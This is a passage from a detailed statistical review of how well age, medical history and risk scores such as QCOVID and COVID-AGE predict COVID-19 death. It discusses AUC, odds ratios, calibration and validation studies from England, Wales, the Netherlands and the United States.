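Among all adults, even the stronger factor adds only 0.01. Among people of similar age it adds 0.10.

Real risk factors are rarely independent of age, since old people have more heart disease, more diabetes and more kidney disease. If the two predictors have a correlation of ρ within each group, the combined difference becomes

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂)/(1 − ρ²)

If age and heart disease have a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives a combined AUC of 0.743, and at 0.35 adding heart disease gives no gain. At that point, the age difference between those who died and those who survived fully accounts for their difference in heart disease, so the diagnosis adds no information beyond age. In the Dutch data, the AUC was 0.742 for age alone and 0.741 with heart disease added. The formula is only a guide here, because heart disease is a yes-or-no factor and does not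 follow a bell curve, but it gets the direction right.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, found the same pattern without relying on the formula. They simulated several thousand combinations of a first and a second predictor, with 1,000 data sets for each. The second predictor added less when the first was already accurate and when the two were correlated, and more when it was common and had a large odds ratio (the odds of death with the factor divided by the odds without it). They then tested, in 8,635 patients with heart failure, whether it helped to know that a doctor had used the word "frail" in the record. This raised the AUC for death within 30 days from 0.636 to 0.641 when added to age, and from 0.753 to 0.754 when added to a ten-input score. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, another simulation study,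 reports that raising the correlation between two predictors from −0.1 to 0.2 lowered the model's AUC from 0.795 to 0.770.

Many weak factors can still add up if they carry separate information. Starting from age alone, with an AUC of 0.74, reaching 0.80 would take six independent factors as strong as heart disease, and reaching 0.85 would take thirteen. For example, the AUC rose among the heart attack patients from 0.759 with age alone to 0.853 when Austin and Steyerberg added 32 more inputs, including blood pressure, heart rate and blood tests on arrival. By the Pythagorean rule, those 32 inputs together contributed slightly more to the prediction than age did. Most of the information in a list of old diagnoses overlaps with age, but measurements of how ill a patient is today overlap much less.

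### Large odds ratios, small gains

Medical papers usually report risk factors as odds ratios, but a factor with a large odds ratio is not necessarily a strong predictor. Chatterjee and colleagues made up two sets of patients to show why.

| | Common factor | Rare factor |
|---|---|---|
| Died, had the factor | 140 | 7 |
| Survived, had the factor | 60 | 3 |
| Died, did not have it | 60 | 60 |
| Survived, did not have it | 140 | 140 |
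| Odds ratio | 5.44 | 5.44 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.54 |

For a yes-or-no factor, the AUC is the average of the share of people who died who had the factor and the share of survivors who did not. Both shares are 70% for the common factor, so its AUC is 70%. The rare factor is absent in 98% of survivors but present in only 7 of the 67 people who died, or 10%, so its AUC is 54%. In nearly nine out of ten pairs of one person who died and one survivor, neither has the rare factor, so it cannot rank one above the other.

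The same rule held for the Dutch patients. Dementia multiplied the odds of death by 4.4, but only 11% of those who died had it, and its AUC was 0.54. Heart disease had half the odds ratio, 2.2, but a higher AUC, because 43% of those who died had it. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* gives a more extreme example, a marker with an odds ratio of 50 that 55% of the sick and 2.4% of the healthy carry. Its AUC is 0.76, about the same as the AUC of age among the Dutch hospital patients.

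Age has a comparatively small odds ratio per year, about 1.13, but everyone has an age and ages vary widely. A difference of one standard deviation, 18 years, multiplies the odds of death by e^(0.12 × 18), or 8.7.

### Why flexible algorithms find little more

When age is the only input, a flexible algorithm can hardly improve on a simple one. Any curve that rises with age ranks people in the same order and so has the same AUC. A neural network or a set of boosted trees can get a higher AUC than a straight line only by ranking some older people below younger ones, and there is little reason to do that except with small children. On the Dutch patients, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.753 with age alone, against 0.742 for a linear rule. It can have gained that 0.011 only by reversing the order of some ages, so it was probably overfitting.

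A flexible algorithm with more inputs could benefit from curved relationships and from interactions, where one factor's effect depends on another. COVID-19 mortality seems to involve few of either. The log of the IFR rises almost in a straight line through adult life. If the disease mostly multiplies risks that people already have, as Bhaskaran and colleagues concluded, then a comorbidity adds about the same amount to the log-odds at every age, and logistic regression already captures that. Interactions exist, but an algorithm has to learn them from deaths, and a group of hospitals may have only a few hundred.

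Chance also limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose half the patients in a ward have a 10% risk of death and the other half a 40% risk, and a model sorts them perfectly into these two groups. Of 100 patients, 25 die, 20 of them from the high-risk half. The high-risk half therefore includes 80% of the deaths, and the low-risk half includes 45 of the 75 survivors, or 60%, so the model's AUC is (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70. No algorithm can do better without new information that separates patients within each half.

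Before the pandemic, the statistician David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that simple methods achieve most of the available accuracy and that the small remainder often disappears in practice. In one illustration, every predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other predictor. The first predictor explains 25% of the variation, the second raises the total to 33% and the third to 37.5%, but no number of them can exceed 50%. Hand also compared three error rates on ten standard data sets: from always guessing the most common class, from linear discriminant analysis (a weighted sum, dating from the 1930s), and from the best published method. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over guessing. In its worst case, guessing was wrong 35% of the time, the linear method 22% and the best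 method 20%.

Hand also argued that complex models can lose their advantage over time because they depend more on fine patterns, which are less stable than broad ones. For example, a decision tree was better than the linear method at identifying which of a British bank's borrowers would default, but its advantage shrank as the mix of customers changed. Most of that advantage had gone by the time the bank could have collected two-year repayment records and started using the tree.

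Friedman's *Comment* (2006), one of several replies the journal published, accepted most of Hand's observations but rejected the conclusion. Friedman compared the methods' error rates on the same ten data sets as ratios. On more than half of the data sets, the linear method made at least 45% more mistakes than the best method, and on one it was wrong 8.3% of the time against 1.4%. A post office whose software misreads twice as many zip codes pays twice as much to redirect the mail, however small both error rates are. Friedman also argued that error rates can miss improvements. They count only whether each case falls on the right side of a threshold, so better probability estimates may improve the ranking of cases without changing the error rate. Modern methods also have a setting that controls how closely they fit the data, so a user who expects change can make them fit less closely.

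Hand (2006) conceded some of this in *Rejoinder*, comparing the two readings of the table to a half-full and a half-empty glass. Hand thought the error ratio was the sensible measure for zip codes, where little changes from year to year, but would not trust even a tenfold reduction in an already tiny error rate where conditions shift quickly. Hand also agreed that good data matter more than the choice of algorithm, and suggested that well-chosen extra variables usually help more than a better algorithm.

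Other replies tested the claim of diminishing returns. Stine (2006), in a second *Comment*, built a counterexample with four predictors that each have the same weak correlation with the outcome. One predictor explains 3% of the variation, two explain 11%, three explain 24%, and all four explain 100%, because their errors cancel when they are added. Stine used it to show that an invented example can support any argument, not as a typical case. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, compared one-question and two-question decision trees on 15 data sets. The second question usually added less than the first, but in four data sets it added clearly more. Gayler (2006), writing from the lending industry in a third *Comment*, observed that differences between methods become hard to see where outcomes are largely unpredictable. Gayler suggested fitting the stable linear part first and then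 fitting a tree to what remains.

Predicting COVID-19 deaths is more like Hand's bank example than Friedman's post office example. The outcome is partly chance, and the effect of age, the strongest predictor, is nearly linear. Treatments, variants and immunity also changed within months, although the oldest hospital patients remained far more likely to die than young adults even under Omicron. Friedman's objection is stronger for inputs such as chest scans, which contain thousands of numbers that no one can sensibly combine into a weighted sum by hand. None of these authors studied medical emergencies of this sort, and only a direct comparison on the same patients can settle how much the choice of algorithm matters.

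### Gains that the AUC hides

These comparisons all measure improvement by the AUC, which many statisticians distrust for that purpose. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, points out that several markers strongly linked to heart disease barely changed the AUC, which led to pessimism about this research. Because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, it can miss large changes in estimated risk among those for whom a doctor has a decision to make. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, describe the same paradox and note that it is worst when the original model already has a high AUC. The criticism applies directly to the COVID-19 work of Chatterjee and colleagues, who kept a factor only if adding it to age raised the AUC by at least 0.01, on the grounds that a smaller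 gain would make no difference in practice.

In a made-up example, 100,000 adults catch the virus. The risk of death is 0.05% for the 60,000 under 50, 0.6% for the 30,000 aged 50 to 69, and 6% for the 10,000 aged 70 or over, which makes 810 deaths. Doctors have a drug that halves the risk and want to give it to anyone with a risk of 5% or more. A model that uses only these three age groups has an AUC of 0.885 and selects everyone aged 70 or over.

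Suppose that 300 of the people aged 50 to 69 have an immune disorder that raises their risk to 6%. A second model includes this disorder. A third model instead includes a blood marker that splits the under-50s into two halves, with risks of 0.09% and 0.01%.

| Model | AUC | People treated | Deaths expected among them without the drug | Net benefit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group only | 0.885 | 10,000 | 600 | 105 |
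| Age group and immune disorder | 0.888 | 10,300 | 618 | 108 |
| Age group and marker in the under-50s | 0.889 | 10,000 | 600 | 105 |

The marker raises the AUC more than the immune disorder does, but it changes nobody's treatment, because everyone under 50 still has a predicted risk far below 5%. The immune disorder raises the AUC by only 0.003, well short of the 0.01 that Chatterjee and colleagues required. Yet it raises the predicted risk of 300 people from 0.6% to 6%, and treating them would save about nine lives, or one for every 33 people treated, the same rate as for the over-70s. Within its age group, the disorder has an odds ratio of nearly 12 but an AUC of just 0.55, because only 18 of the group's 180 deaths occur among people who have it.

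The objection is correct about these patients, and a model that left out the disorder would work badly for them, but it does less to weaken the claim about whole populations. Net benefit rises by only 3%, because 300 people is a small group and the age rule already finds 600 of the deaths. A small gain in AUC can mean a large gain for a few people or no useful gain for anyone, and AUC alone does not show which.

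The best known of the proposed replacements is the net reclassification index, which counts how many of the people who died moved to a higher risk category under the new model and how many survivors moved to a lower one. It tends to reward useless markers. Enserro and Miller cite work in which the version without fixed categories gave very high scores to models with a worthless marker added, and Cook warns that poorly calibrated models can produce a false improvement.

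Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC, but only as a measure of how well a model ranks people by risk. They reject the common complaint that it is misleading when deaths are rare. They advise against the usual substitute, the area under the precision-recall curve, because it ignores people correctly left untreated and changes with how common the outcome is. They also argue that no AUC is high enough to show by itself that a model is useful. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, the spread of predicted risks among people with and without the outcome, and the net benefit at thresholds doctors would use.

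## Health-record studies of whole populations

By the bell-curve formula, age alone should rank a country's adults by their risk of dying from COVID-19 with an AUC of roughly 0.90 to 0.94. General practices in England keep electronic records of diagnoses, prescriptions and measurements such as weight. Researchers can link these records to death certificates to check that figure against real deaths and see how much medical history adds.

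### Hazard ratios from 17 million records

In the spring of 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built OpenSAFELY, a platform for analyzing patients' records inside the secure data center of the company that stores them. In their first large study, published in *Nature* that year, they followed 17,278,392 adults, about 40% of England's adults, from 1 February to 6 May 2020. COVID-19 killed 10,926 of them, or 0.06%.

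The study's Cox regression included all the risk factors at once and produced a hazard ratio for each, which is the death rate of people with the factor divided by the rate of otherwise similar people without it. The ratios below come from *OpenSAFELY*, Johns Hopkins University's review of the study. The last column converts each ratio into an equivalent number of years of age. People over 80 had a hazard ratio of 20.61 relative to people in their fifties and are about 30 years older, so each year of age adds about ln(20.61)/30 = 0.10 to the log of the hazard. A factor's equivalent in years is therefore ln(hazard ratio)/0.10.

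| Comparison | Hazard ratio | Equivalent in years of age |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or over, against 50 to 59 | 20.61 | 30 |
| Most deprived fifth of areas, against least deprived | 1.80 | 6 |
| Men, against women | 1.59 | 5 |
| Black, against white | 1.48 | 4 |
| South Asian, against white | 1.44 | 4 |
| Mixed ethnicity, against white | 1.43 | 4 |

Diabetes and obesity also raised the risk, and the effect of diabetes, at least, seems to fall in the same range. Personnel Today, a trade magazine, reports that a calculator that drew on these records counts well-controlled type 2 diabetes as four extra years of age, which at this slope means a hazard ratio of about 1.5. The unadjusted difference in deaths is much larger. In the later OpenSAFELY study by Bhaskaran and colleagues, 0.34% of adults with well-controlled diabetes died of COVID-19 between February and early November 2020, compared with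 0.07% of adults without diabetes. Most of that fivefold difference must come from age and other illnesses.

High blood pressure and smoking also overlap with other risk factors. Both were associated with higher mortality when the researchers adjusted only for age and sex, but neither was after they adjusted for all the other factors. Diabetes and obesity explained much of the change for high blood pressure, and chronic lung disease explained much of it for smoking.

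Gaps in the data probably made some of these estimates less accurate. Ethnicity was missing for 26% of people and obesity for 22%, and only 17% of London practices took part. The ratios also cover the whole population, infected or not, so part of each may come from exposure to the virus, which can change within months. Bhaskaran and colleagues found that at the start of the second wave, from September to early November 2020, South Asian adults still had higher odds of COVID-19 death than white adults, but the other minority groups no longer did. In the first wave, dementia raised the odds of COVID-19 death more than the odds of other deaths, probably because of outbreaks in care homes. By the second wave it raised both about equally. Some of the weights in a model fitted to the first wave therefore reflect who was exposed to the virus that spring.

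### Age alone, a disease count and the full record

The 2022 comparison by Williamson and colleagues, with its 11,972,947 adults and 7,999 deaths, used the same platform to test how many facts a good prediction needs. The researchers left out households of more than ten people, and so most care homes. They fitted four models:

- The "age-sex" model used ten age groups, sex and the interaction between the two.
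- The "comorbidities" model added ethnicity, whether the person lived in an urban or rural area, and the number of diseases they had (none, one, two, or three or more), whichever diseases those were.
- The "selected" model kept the predictors that survived the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero.
- The "full" model used all 36 candidate predictors and every interaction with age and sex.

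To save computing time, the researchers fitted the models to everyone who died and a weighted random sample of 319,917 people. They then tested the models on the whole cohort in three 28-day windows: the start of March, the height of the wave and the last four weeks.

The "selected" models have an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 across all adults. Age alone does nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.89 calculated from the deaths in each of six age groups. Exact ages would do a little better, since this calculation treats everyone over 80 as equally at risk.

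The picture changes within narrower age ranges. These are the AUCs at the height of the wave, when 4,471 people died:

| Group | Age and sex | Comorbidities | Selected | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–69 | 0.794 | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.921 |
| Men 18–69 | 0.815 | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.915 |
| Women 70–79 | 0.593 | 0.775 | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| Men 70–79 | 0.560 | 0.730 | 0.776 | 0.796 |
| Women 80 and over | 0.631 | 0.705 | 0.746 | 0.776 |
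| Men 80 and over | 0.633 | 0.688 | 0.731 | 0.763 |

Among people under 70, the "comorbidities" model, which uses age, a disease count and a few demographic facts, reached 0.89 to 0.92 and came within 0.03 of the full model in every window. Age and sex alone reached only about 0.80, so the study does not show that age is enough to predict mortality in this group.

Among people in their seventies, age and sex did barely better than chance, as the bell-curve formula would predict for a ten-year band. Medical information helped most in this group. At the height of the wave, the full model scored 0.24 higher than age and sex alone for both women and men in their seventies, compared with about 0.14 higher for people over 80 and 0.10 to 0.13 higher for those under 70.

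Knowing which diseases a person had, not just how many, also mattered more after 70. In the last two windows, the full model beat the disease count by 0.06 to 0.10 in people over 70. In the first window, which had only 455 deaths at all ages, the difference was close to zero, and the disease count did slightly better for women over 80.

Williamson and colleagues concluded that policies to cut deaths across a population may not need to distinguish between diseases in detail, and that the cost of running complex models in routine care may not be justified. The results reasonably support this for people under 70, but less so for people above 70, among whom 80% of the deaths occurred. However, the test probably favored the full model somewhat, because most of the people in the test windows also belonged to the population whose deaths the researchers used to fit it. They did not correct for overfitting,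 and a correction would tend to lower the measured performance of the full model most, because it has 36 predictors and all their interactions.

### Predictions when infection levels change

The models that ignored infection levels missed the tenfold rise in deaths at the height of the wave but still ranked people well. The formula for the predicted risk shows why both can happen:

p = 1 − S^exp(βx) ≈ −ln(S) × exp(βx)

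Here S is the chance that a person with none of the risk factors does not die of COVID-19 within 28 days, and βx is the weighted sum of a person's characteristics. The approximation holds when risks are small, as they are here. If infections rise tenfold for everyone, −ln(S) rises about tenfold and exp(βx) stays the same, so everyone's risk rises by the same factor and their ranking by risk does not change. The calibration intercept, which measures the overall error in predictions on the log scale, was 2.30 in that window, equivalent to a factor of about 10 (e^2.30 ≈ 10).

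To let the baseline change over time, Williamson and colleagues divided the spring into 73 overlapping 28-day studies, starting on successive days. Each study used the infection level on its first day as an input and counted deaths over the 28 days. Combined, the studies had nearly 900 million rows of data. No one had direct counts of infections for small areas, so the researchers tried three substitutes. The table gives the average predicted risk divided by the average observed risk, so 1.0 means the two match.

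| Infection measure in the model | Start of March | Height of the wave | Last 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Estimates from an epidemic model, by region and age | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Suspected cases in local general practices | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| COVID-19 visits to local emergency departments | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The epidemic model's estimates corrected most of the error, but they are hard to produce in real time. The two measures that a health service could collect automatically worked well at the wave's peak but overestimated risk when infections were low. Emergency visits did worst in early March, probably because they were then so rare that the local rates were mostly noise.

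Two further tests also showed that the correction was less reliable than the table suggests. In one, the researchers refitted the models without the last 28 days of data and then predicted deaths in those days. The version that used the epidemic model's estimates predicted 1.9 times as many deaths as occurred, compared with 1.2 times before, though its AUC stayed at 0.94. The refitting data came from a rising epidemic, but the epidemic was falling during those 28 days.

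In the other test, they left out one region at a time. In early March, Londoners died at a rate of 0.0102%, but a model fitted to the rest of England without any infection measure predicted 0.0024%. Adding estimates of infection raised the prediction to 0.0081%. In the South West, where the observed risk was 0.0014%, adding them made the prediction slightly worse, raising it from 0.0042% to 0.0047%. The AUC in the omitted region was above 0.90 in nearly every case, with the main exception being the North West in early March. Ranking people by age and illness therefore works well across places and months, but predicting their probability of death requires a new estimate of infection levels.

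### COVID-AGE: disease as extra years

Doctors who advise employers needed a simpler tool that they could explain to a worker in a few minutes. The Association of Local Authority Medical Advisors, a British group of occupational physicians, offered COVID-AGE, which expresses each risk factor as a number of years and adds them to the person's real age. *Risk of adverse outcome of COVID-19 among patients in secure psychiatric services* reports that the tool derives from the study of 17 million records. The reference person is a healthy white man, whose covid-age is his own age. The tool converts risk into years in the same way as the last column of the hazard-ratio table above.

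*Application of layers of protection analysis to prevent coronavirus infection* assigns a covid-age of 77 to an Asian man of 62 with a body-mass index (BMI) of 40 or more and otherwise good health, because his ethnicity and weight together add 15 years. The estimated death rate at that covid-age is 13 to 52 per 1,000 people infected, with a middle estimate of 26. A white man of 40 with a BMI of 30 to 35 has a covid-age of 45 and a middle estimate of about 1 death per 1,000 infected. A white woman of the same age and BMI has a covid-age of 40, because being female subtracts the five years that her weight adds.

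Between covid-ages of 45 and 77, the estimated risk rises 27-fold, or about 10% per year. The 62-year-old's 15 extra years therefore make his risk four to five times that of a healthy white man of his age. On Levin and colleagues' curve, the IFR of an average 77-year-old is 5.8%, which is above the tool's entire range for that covid-age. Some of that gap is expected because the tool's reference man is healthier than the average 77-year-old.

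COVID-AGE ranked people about as well as the disease count did. In Williamson and colleagues' test, its AUC was 0.89 to 0.92 among people under 70. Among women under 70, it beat the full model in the first window (0.908 versus 0.892). At the height of the wave, its AUC was about 0.08 lower than the full model's among people over 80. The test favored COVID-AGE because the tool's weights came from many of the same patients. The researchers did not check its calibration because its main purpose is to sort people into levels of risk.

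Adding a fixed number of years for each disease assumes that the disease multiplies risk equally at every age, which is only roughly true. Type 2 diabetes and excess weight both raise relative risk more in younger adults. A study of almost 7 million English records, described in Scimex's *Being overweight or underweight could increase your risk of severe COVID-19*, found that excess weight had the largest effect in people under 40 and little effect in those over 80. Adding years can also count the same risk twice. Personnel Today reports that COVID-AGE adds eight years for high blood pressure, although the first OpenSAFELY study found that it was no longer linked to higher mortality after full adjustment.

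### QCOVID

*Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality* (Clift, Coupland and colleagues, 2020) describes an English model built from a different set of records, those of 1,205 general practices. The researchers randomly assigned three-quarters of the practices to building the model and kept the rest for testing. The first group had 6.08 million adults, of whom 4,384 died of COVID-19 between 24 January and 30 April 2020. The second had 2.17 million adults and 1,722 deaths. The government later used QCOVID to extend shielding, its advice to the most vulnerable to stay at home.

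The researchers fitted separate equations for men and women, using a form of Cox regression that accounts for deaths from other causes. They modeled the effects of age and BMI as curves instead of straight lines. The other predictors were ethnicity, neighborhood deprivation, care home residence, homelessness, and a long list of diseases and drugs. The lasso kept every predictor, so the researchers removed by hand those with few deaths and a hazard ratio close to 1 or an effect that made no clinical sense.

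In the practices kept for testing, the AUC was 0.928 for men and 0.933 for women. In May and June 2020 it was 0.933 for men and 0.952 for women. Six age groups alone reach an AUC of 0.89 on OpenSAFELY records, so it is misleading to contrast these results, as Clift and colleagues do, with the 0.77 from the first OpenSAFELY study. That figure is probably lower because its calculation left out part of the difference in age.

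Clift and colleagues report deaths by age but no age-only model. Calculating an AUC from those deaths, using eight age groups with men and women together, gives 0.91 in the practices used to build QCOVID. QCOVID's dozens of other inputs therefore add about 0.02. Age predicts hospital admission less well, with an AUC of 0.79 by the same calculation, while QCOVID reaches 0.85 for women and 0.86 for men. People admitted were 70 years old on average and those who died were 80, so the risk of admission rises less steeply with age, and other inputs can improve the prediction more.

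QCOVID also "explained" 73.1% of the variation in time to death among men. The phrase suggests that the model foresees nearly three-quarters of what happens, but the measure mostly reflects how widely risk is spread:

R² = v/(v + π²/6)

Here v is the variance of the predicted log risks, and π²/6, or 1.645, is the variance that chance adds to the timing of a death in this kind of model. For men, v was about 4.46, which gives an R² of 4.46/(4.46 + 1.645), or 73.1%. Age alone achieves an AUC of 0.91, which corresponds to a v of about 3.5 and an R² of 68%.

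### Who lands in the highest-risk group

QCOVID's gain of 0.02 in AUC looks more useful for choosing a small group to protect. The table compares an age-based rule with QCOVID when each selects about the same share of adults.

| Age rule | Share of adults selected | Share of deaths | Closest QCOVID group | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and over | 1.3% | 23% | Top 1% | 41% |
| 80 and over | 6.2% | 62% | Top 6% | 79% |
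| 70 and over | 15.8% | 82% | Top 16% | 92% |
| 60 and over | 28.2% | 93% | Top 25% | 96% |

The age figures come from the practices used to build the model and the QCOVID figures come from the practices used to test it, but the two groups were similar. If 6% of adults are to get special protection, QCOVID would reach about 290 more of the 1,722 people who died than a cutoff at age 80. If the program can cover a quarter of adults, it hardly matters whether they are chosen by QCOVID or by age.

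Some of that advantage came from the conditions of one spring. Care-home residents made up 0.6% of the adults but 24% of the deaths. QCOVID placed 80% of these residents, and 90% of people with dementia, in the top 5% of predicted risk. Care-home residence and dementia are both signs of frailty, but they also marked where the virus was spreading. Adding care-home residence to an age cutoff would presumably recover part of the gain with one extra question.

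For younger people with a serious condition, the estimated risk differs much more from an age-only model's estimate. Clift and colleagues give the example of a white woman of 30 with Down's syndrome and a BMI of 40, whom an age-only model would rank among the safest adults in the country. Her risk of catching and dying of COVID-19 over about 90 days was 0.024%, or 1 in 4,184, about 60 times that of a white woman of the same age with a BMI of 25 and no other risk factors. This was about the average risk for people in their fifties, and people in their eighties died at 24 times that rate. The paper's other example is a Black African man of 55 with type 2 diabetes, whose risk was 0.11%. That was nearly 11 times the risk of a white man of his age without risk factors, and between the averages for people in their sixties and seventies.

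### Tests elsewhere and later versions

Researchers in Wales tested the original QCOVID equations on 1,956,760 adults, of whom 1,192 died in the first period. Lyons (2022) reports the results by narrow age group, which shows how much QCOVID adds to age. Within a five-year band, age alone would have an AUC of about 0.55. QCOVID reached 0.85 for women and 0.83 for men aged 60 to 64, 0.75 and 0.72 at ages 80 to 84, and 0.69 for both sexes over 90. The results for people under 50 are too uncertain to interpret because only 23 of them died.

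Across all ages, QCOVID again improved only slightly on age alone. In Wales, age groups alone give an AUC of 0.89, and QCOVID reached 0.93 among white adults, who made up 89% of the cohort. It reached this even though BMI was missing for 43% of the Welsh adults, compared with 15% in the English practices. The 5% of Welsh men with the highest predicted risk accounted for only 60% of male deaths, and the corresponding 5% of women for 65% of female deaths, compared with 76% for the top 5% of both sexes combined in England. A separate English validation covered nearly 35 million adults, with 26,985 deaths in the first period, and age groups alone give an AUC of 0.89 there too.

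QCOVID's probabilities also went out of date as infection levels changed. In May and June 2020 it underestimated the risk of death for the people at highest risk. Clift and colleagues corrected most of this error by re-estimating the baseline, the S in the formula above, from the newer deaths without changing the weights.

Later versions also had to account for vaccination and new variants. *External validation of the QCovid 2 and 3 risk prediction algorithms* (Kerr, Millington and colleagues, 2023) tested two of them in a national cohort in Scotland, and *An external validation of the QCOVID3 risk prediction algorithm* (Lyons, Nafilyan and colleagues, 2023) used 1.66 million vaccinated adults in Wales. Clift and colleagues had originally wanted to predict the risk of death once infected, which would not depend on how common infection was, but they could not do so in the spring of 2020 because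 only people ill enough to go to hospital were getting tests. By the omicron wave testing was widespread, and Hippisley-Cox and colleagues built QCOVID4 from people with a positive test. Its probabilities no longer depend directly on how much virus is circulating, but they do depend on who takes a test, as a case fatality rate does.

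## Adding medical data to age in infected patients

QCOVID and the OpenSAFELY models cover populations in which most people never caught the virus. Once someone has tested positive, a doctor can also use the patient's old records, measurements of the current illness, or a judgment of how frail the patient was beforehand. These sources differ widely in how much they improve on a prediction from age alone.

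### Medical history from before the infection

Chatterjee and colleagues wanted a model that could also be used to advise people who had not yet caught the virus, so they left out symptoms, scans and blood tests. They built it on data from 2,337 patients at nine Dutch hospitals, of whom 568 (24.3%) died in hospital or within 21 days of discharge. The 22 features were age, sex, smoking, a few other personal facts such as pregnancy and work in healthcare, and 16 diseases or conditions.

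The researchers chose the inputs in three ways. The lasso kept eight: age, sex, smoking, diabetes, dementia, cancer, and chronic neurological and liver disease. Second, they compared each feature with 1,000 columns of random numbers and kept it only if its AUC was significantly better than at least 950 of them. Age, smoking, high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic heart disease passed, and they combined these five in a random forest. Third, they paired age with each of the other 21 features and required their minimum gain of 0.01 in both AUC and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of deaths a model flags) and specificity (the share of survivors it leaves unflagged). No feature passed, so this method produced no model.

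The researchers then tested the models on 478 patients from a hospital in Liège, Belgium:

| Model | AUC, Dutch patients | AUC, Belgian patients | Sensitivity in Belgium | Specificity in Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.74 | 0.85 | 71% | 84% |
| Eight inputs, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.84 | 61% | 83% |
| Five inputs, random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 68% | 84% |

No model beat age alone in Belgium, but Chatterjee and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that age "outperformed all modeling attempts", because the five-input model tied it in AUC. Only 41 of the Belgian patients died. The age-only model flagged 29 of them and the eight-input model flagged 25, so age's apparent lead comes from four people. The eight-input model's AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.89, which is too wide to rule out a real gain or loss of a few hundredths. The Dutch data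 include 14 times as many deaths and suggest that medical history adds about 0.02 to the AUC, which the researchers considered too little to justify collecting seven more inputs.

The features were also crude. All except age and smoking were yes-or-no facts, and "chronic cardiac disease" covered conditions from a past heart attack to a congenital defect. The hospitals had not recorded BMI consistently, and the researchers accept that including it might have improved on age alone. Some features that looked informative were mostly substitutes for age. Healthcare workers' odds of death were about a sixth of other patients', presumably because they were of working age, but adding healthcare-worker status to age raised the AUC only from 0.742 to 0.743.

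Campbell, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline Human Metabolic Profiling and Risk of Death from COVID-19*, used years of measurements instead of yes-or-no diagnoses. They studied 329,491 people in the US Department of Veterans Affairs COVID-19 registry as of September 2021, of whom 17,934 (5.4%) died of any cause within 60 days of a positive test. The data covered 11 routine measurements, including blood pressure, oxygen saturation, BMI, kidney function, cholesterol and long-term blood sugar. Some readings went back to 1997, and the researchers excluded any from the last 14 days before the test. They calculated 13 summaries of each measurement, such as the latest value, the number of days outside the target range, the number of relapses and the variation between readings. This gave 143 candidate inputs. A stepwise regression, which adds and removes inputs according to their statistical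 significance, kept 49 of them.

The 49 measures had an AUC of 0.785, and age alone had an AUC of 0.783. Age was not among the 143 candidates. Campbell and colleagues left it out because they expected it to displace the measurements correlated with it, and they wanted a model that pointed to treatable causes of death. They fitted no model containing both age and the laboratory measures, so the 0.002 difference does not measure how much laboratory history adds to age. The study shows that a long laboratory history ranks veterans about as well as age does, but not how well the two would rank them together.

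The rule for combining two predictors gives a range of possible answers:

| Correlation between age and the laboratory measures | AUC of the two together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |

The correlation is probably high. For example, the number of days outside the target range tends to grow with the length of a patient's record, as Campbell and colleagues acknowledge, so it partly measures the patient's age.

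Leaving age out also makes the model's weights hard to interpret, which weakens the researchers' main reason for excluding it. In the final model, a higher BMI and a higher diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings) were associated with a lower risk of death. Campbell and colleagues suggest better nutrition and better blood flow to the heart as explanations. But both measurements tend to fall in old age, so in a model without age, higher values may just indicate that a patient is younger.

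Missing data also limit the study. The researchers dropped the 27% of patients without a complete set of measures from the main model, leaving 239,393. Some summaries exist only for people with at least two abnormal readings in a row, so healthy veterans with normal results have no value for them. The findings therefore apply to people with some chronic abnormality. The researchers also tested the model on the same patients they used to build it, though with so many deaths it probably overfitted only slightly. The Charlson and Elixhauser indices, two standard ways to turn a list of diagnoses into a score, did clearly worse than age, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.73.

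Estiri, Strasser and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, put age and medical history in the same model. They studied 16,709 people who tested positive in a Boston hospital network between March and November 2020 and had at least a year of earlier records; 830 of them died. The researchers ignored records from the 14 days before the test so that early symptoms of COVID-19 would not be counted as medical history. An algorithm reduced more than 53,100 kinds of diagnosis and medication entry to 1,000, favoring those that were common and informative about death, and a clinician grouped these into 46 conditions. The researchers entered the conditions and five demographic facts, including age, as 51 inputs to a boosted regression, which builds up the effects in small steps and can leave out weak inputs.

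Estiri and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.898 across all ages. They report no age-only model, but an AUC of 0.85 for age alone can be calculated from their counts of deaths in four age groups. Using exact ages would raise this to about 0.87, because exact ages would also correctly rank about two-thirds of the pairs within the same age group (16% of all pairs). Medical history and the other demographic data therefore add roughly 0.03.

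Medical history improves prediction more within age groups, for which the researchers fitted separate models. The AUC was 0.79 at ages 45 to 65, 0.75 at 65 to 85 and 0.69 over 85. By the bell-curve formula, age alone would give an AUC of 0.66 to 0.69 within a 20-year band, so medical history adds about 0.1 in middle age and somewhat less at older ages. An ordinary logistic regression with the same inputs reached only 0.69 at ages 45 to 65, no better than the estimate for age alone. It probably overfitted, because that group had only 142 deaths, fewer than three per input.

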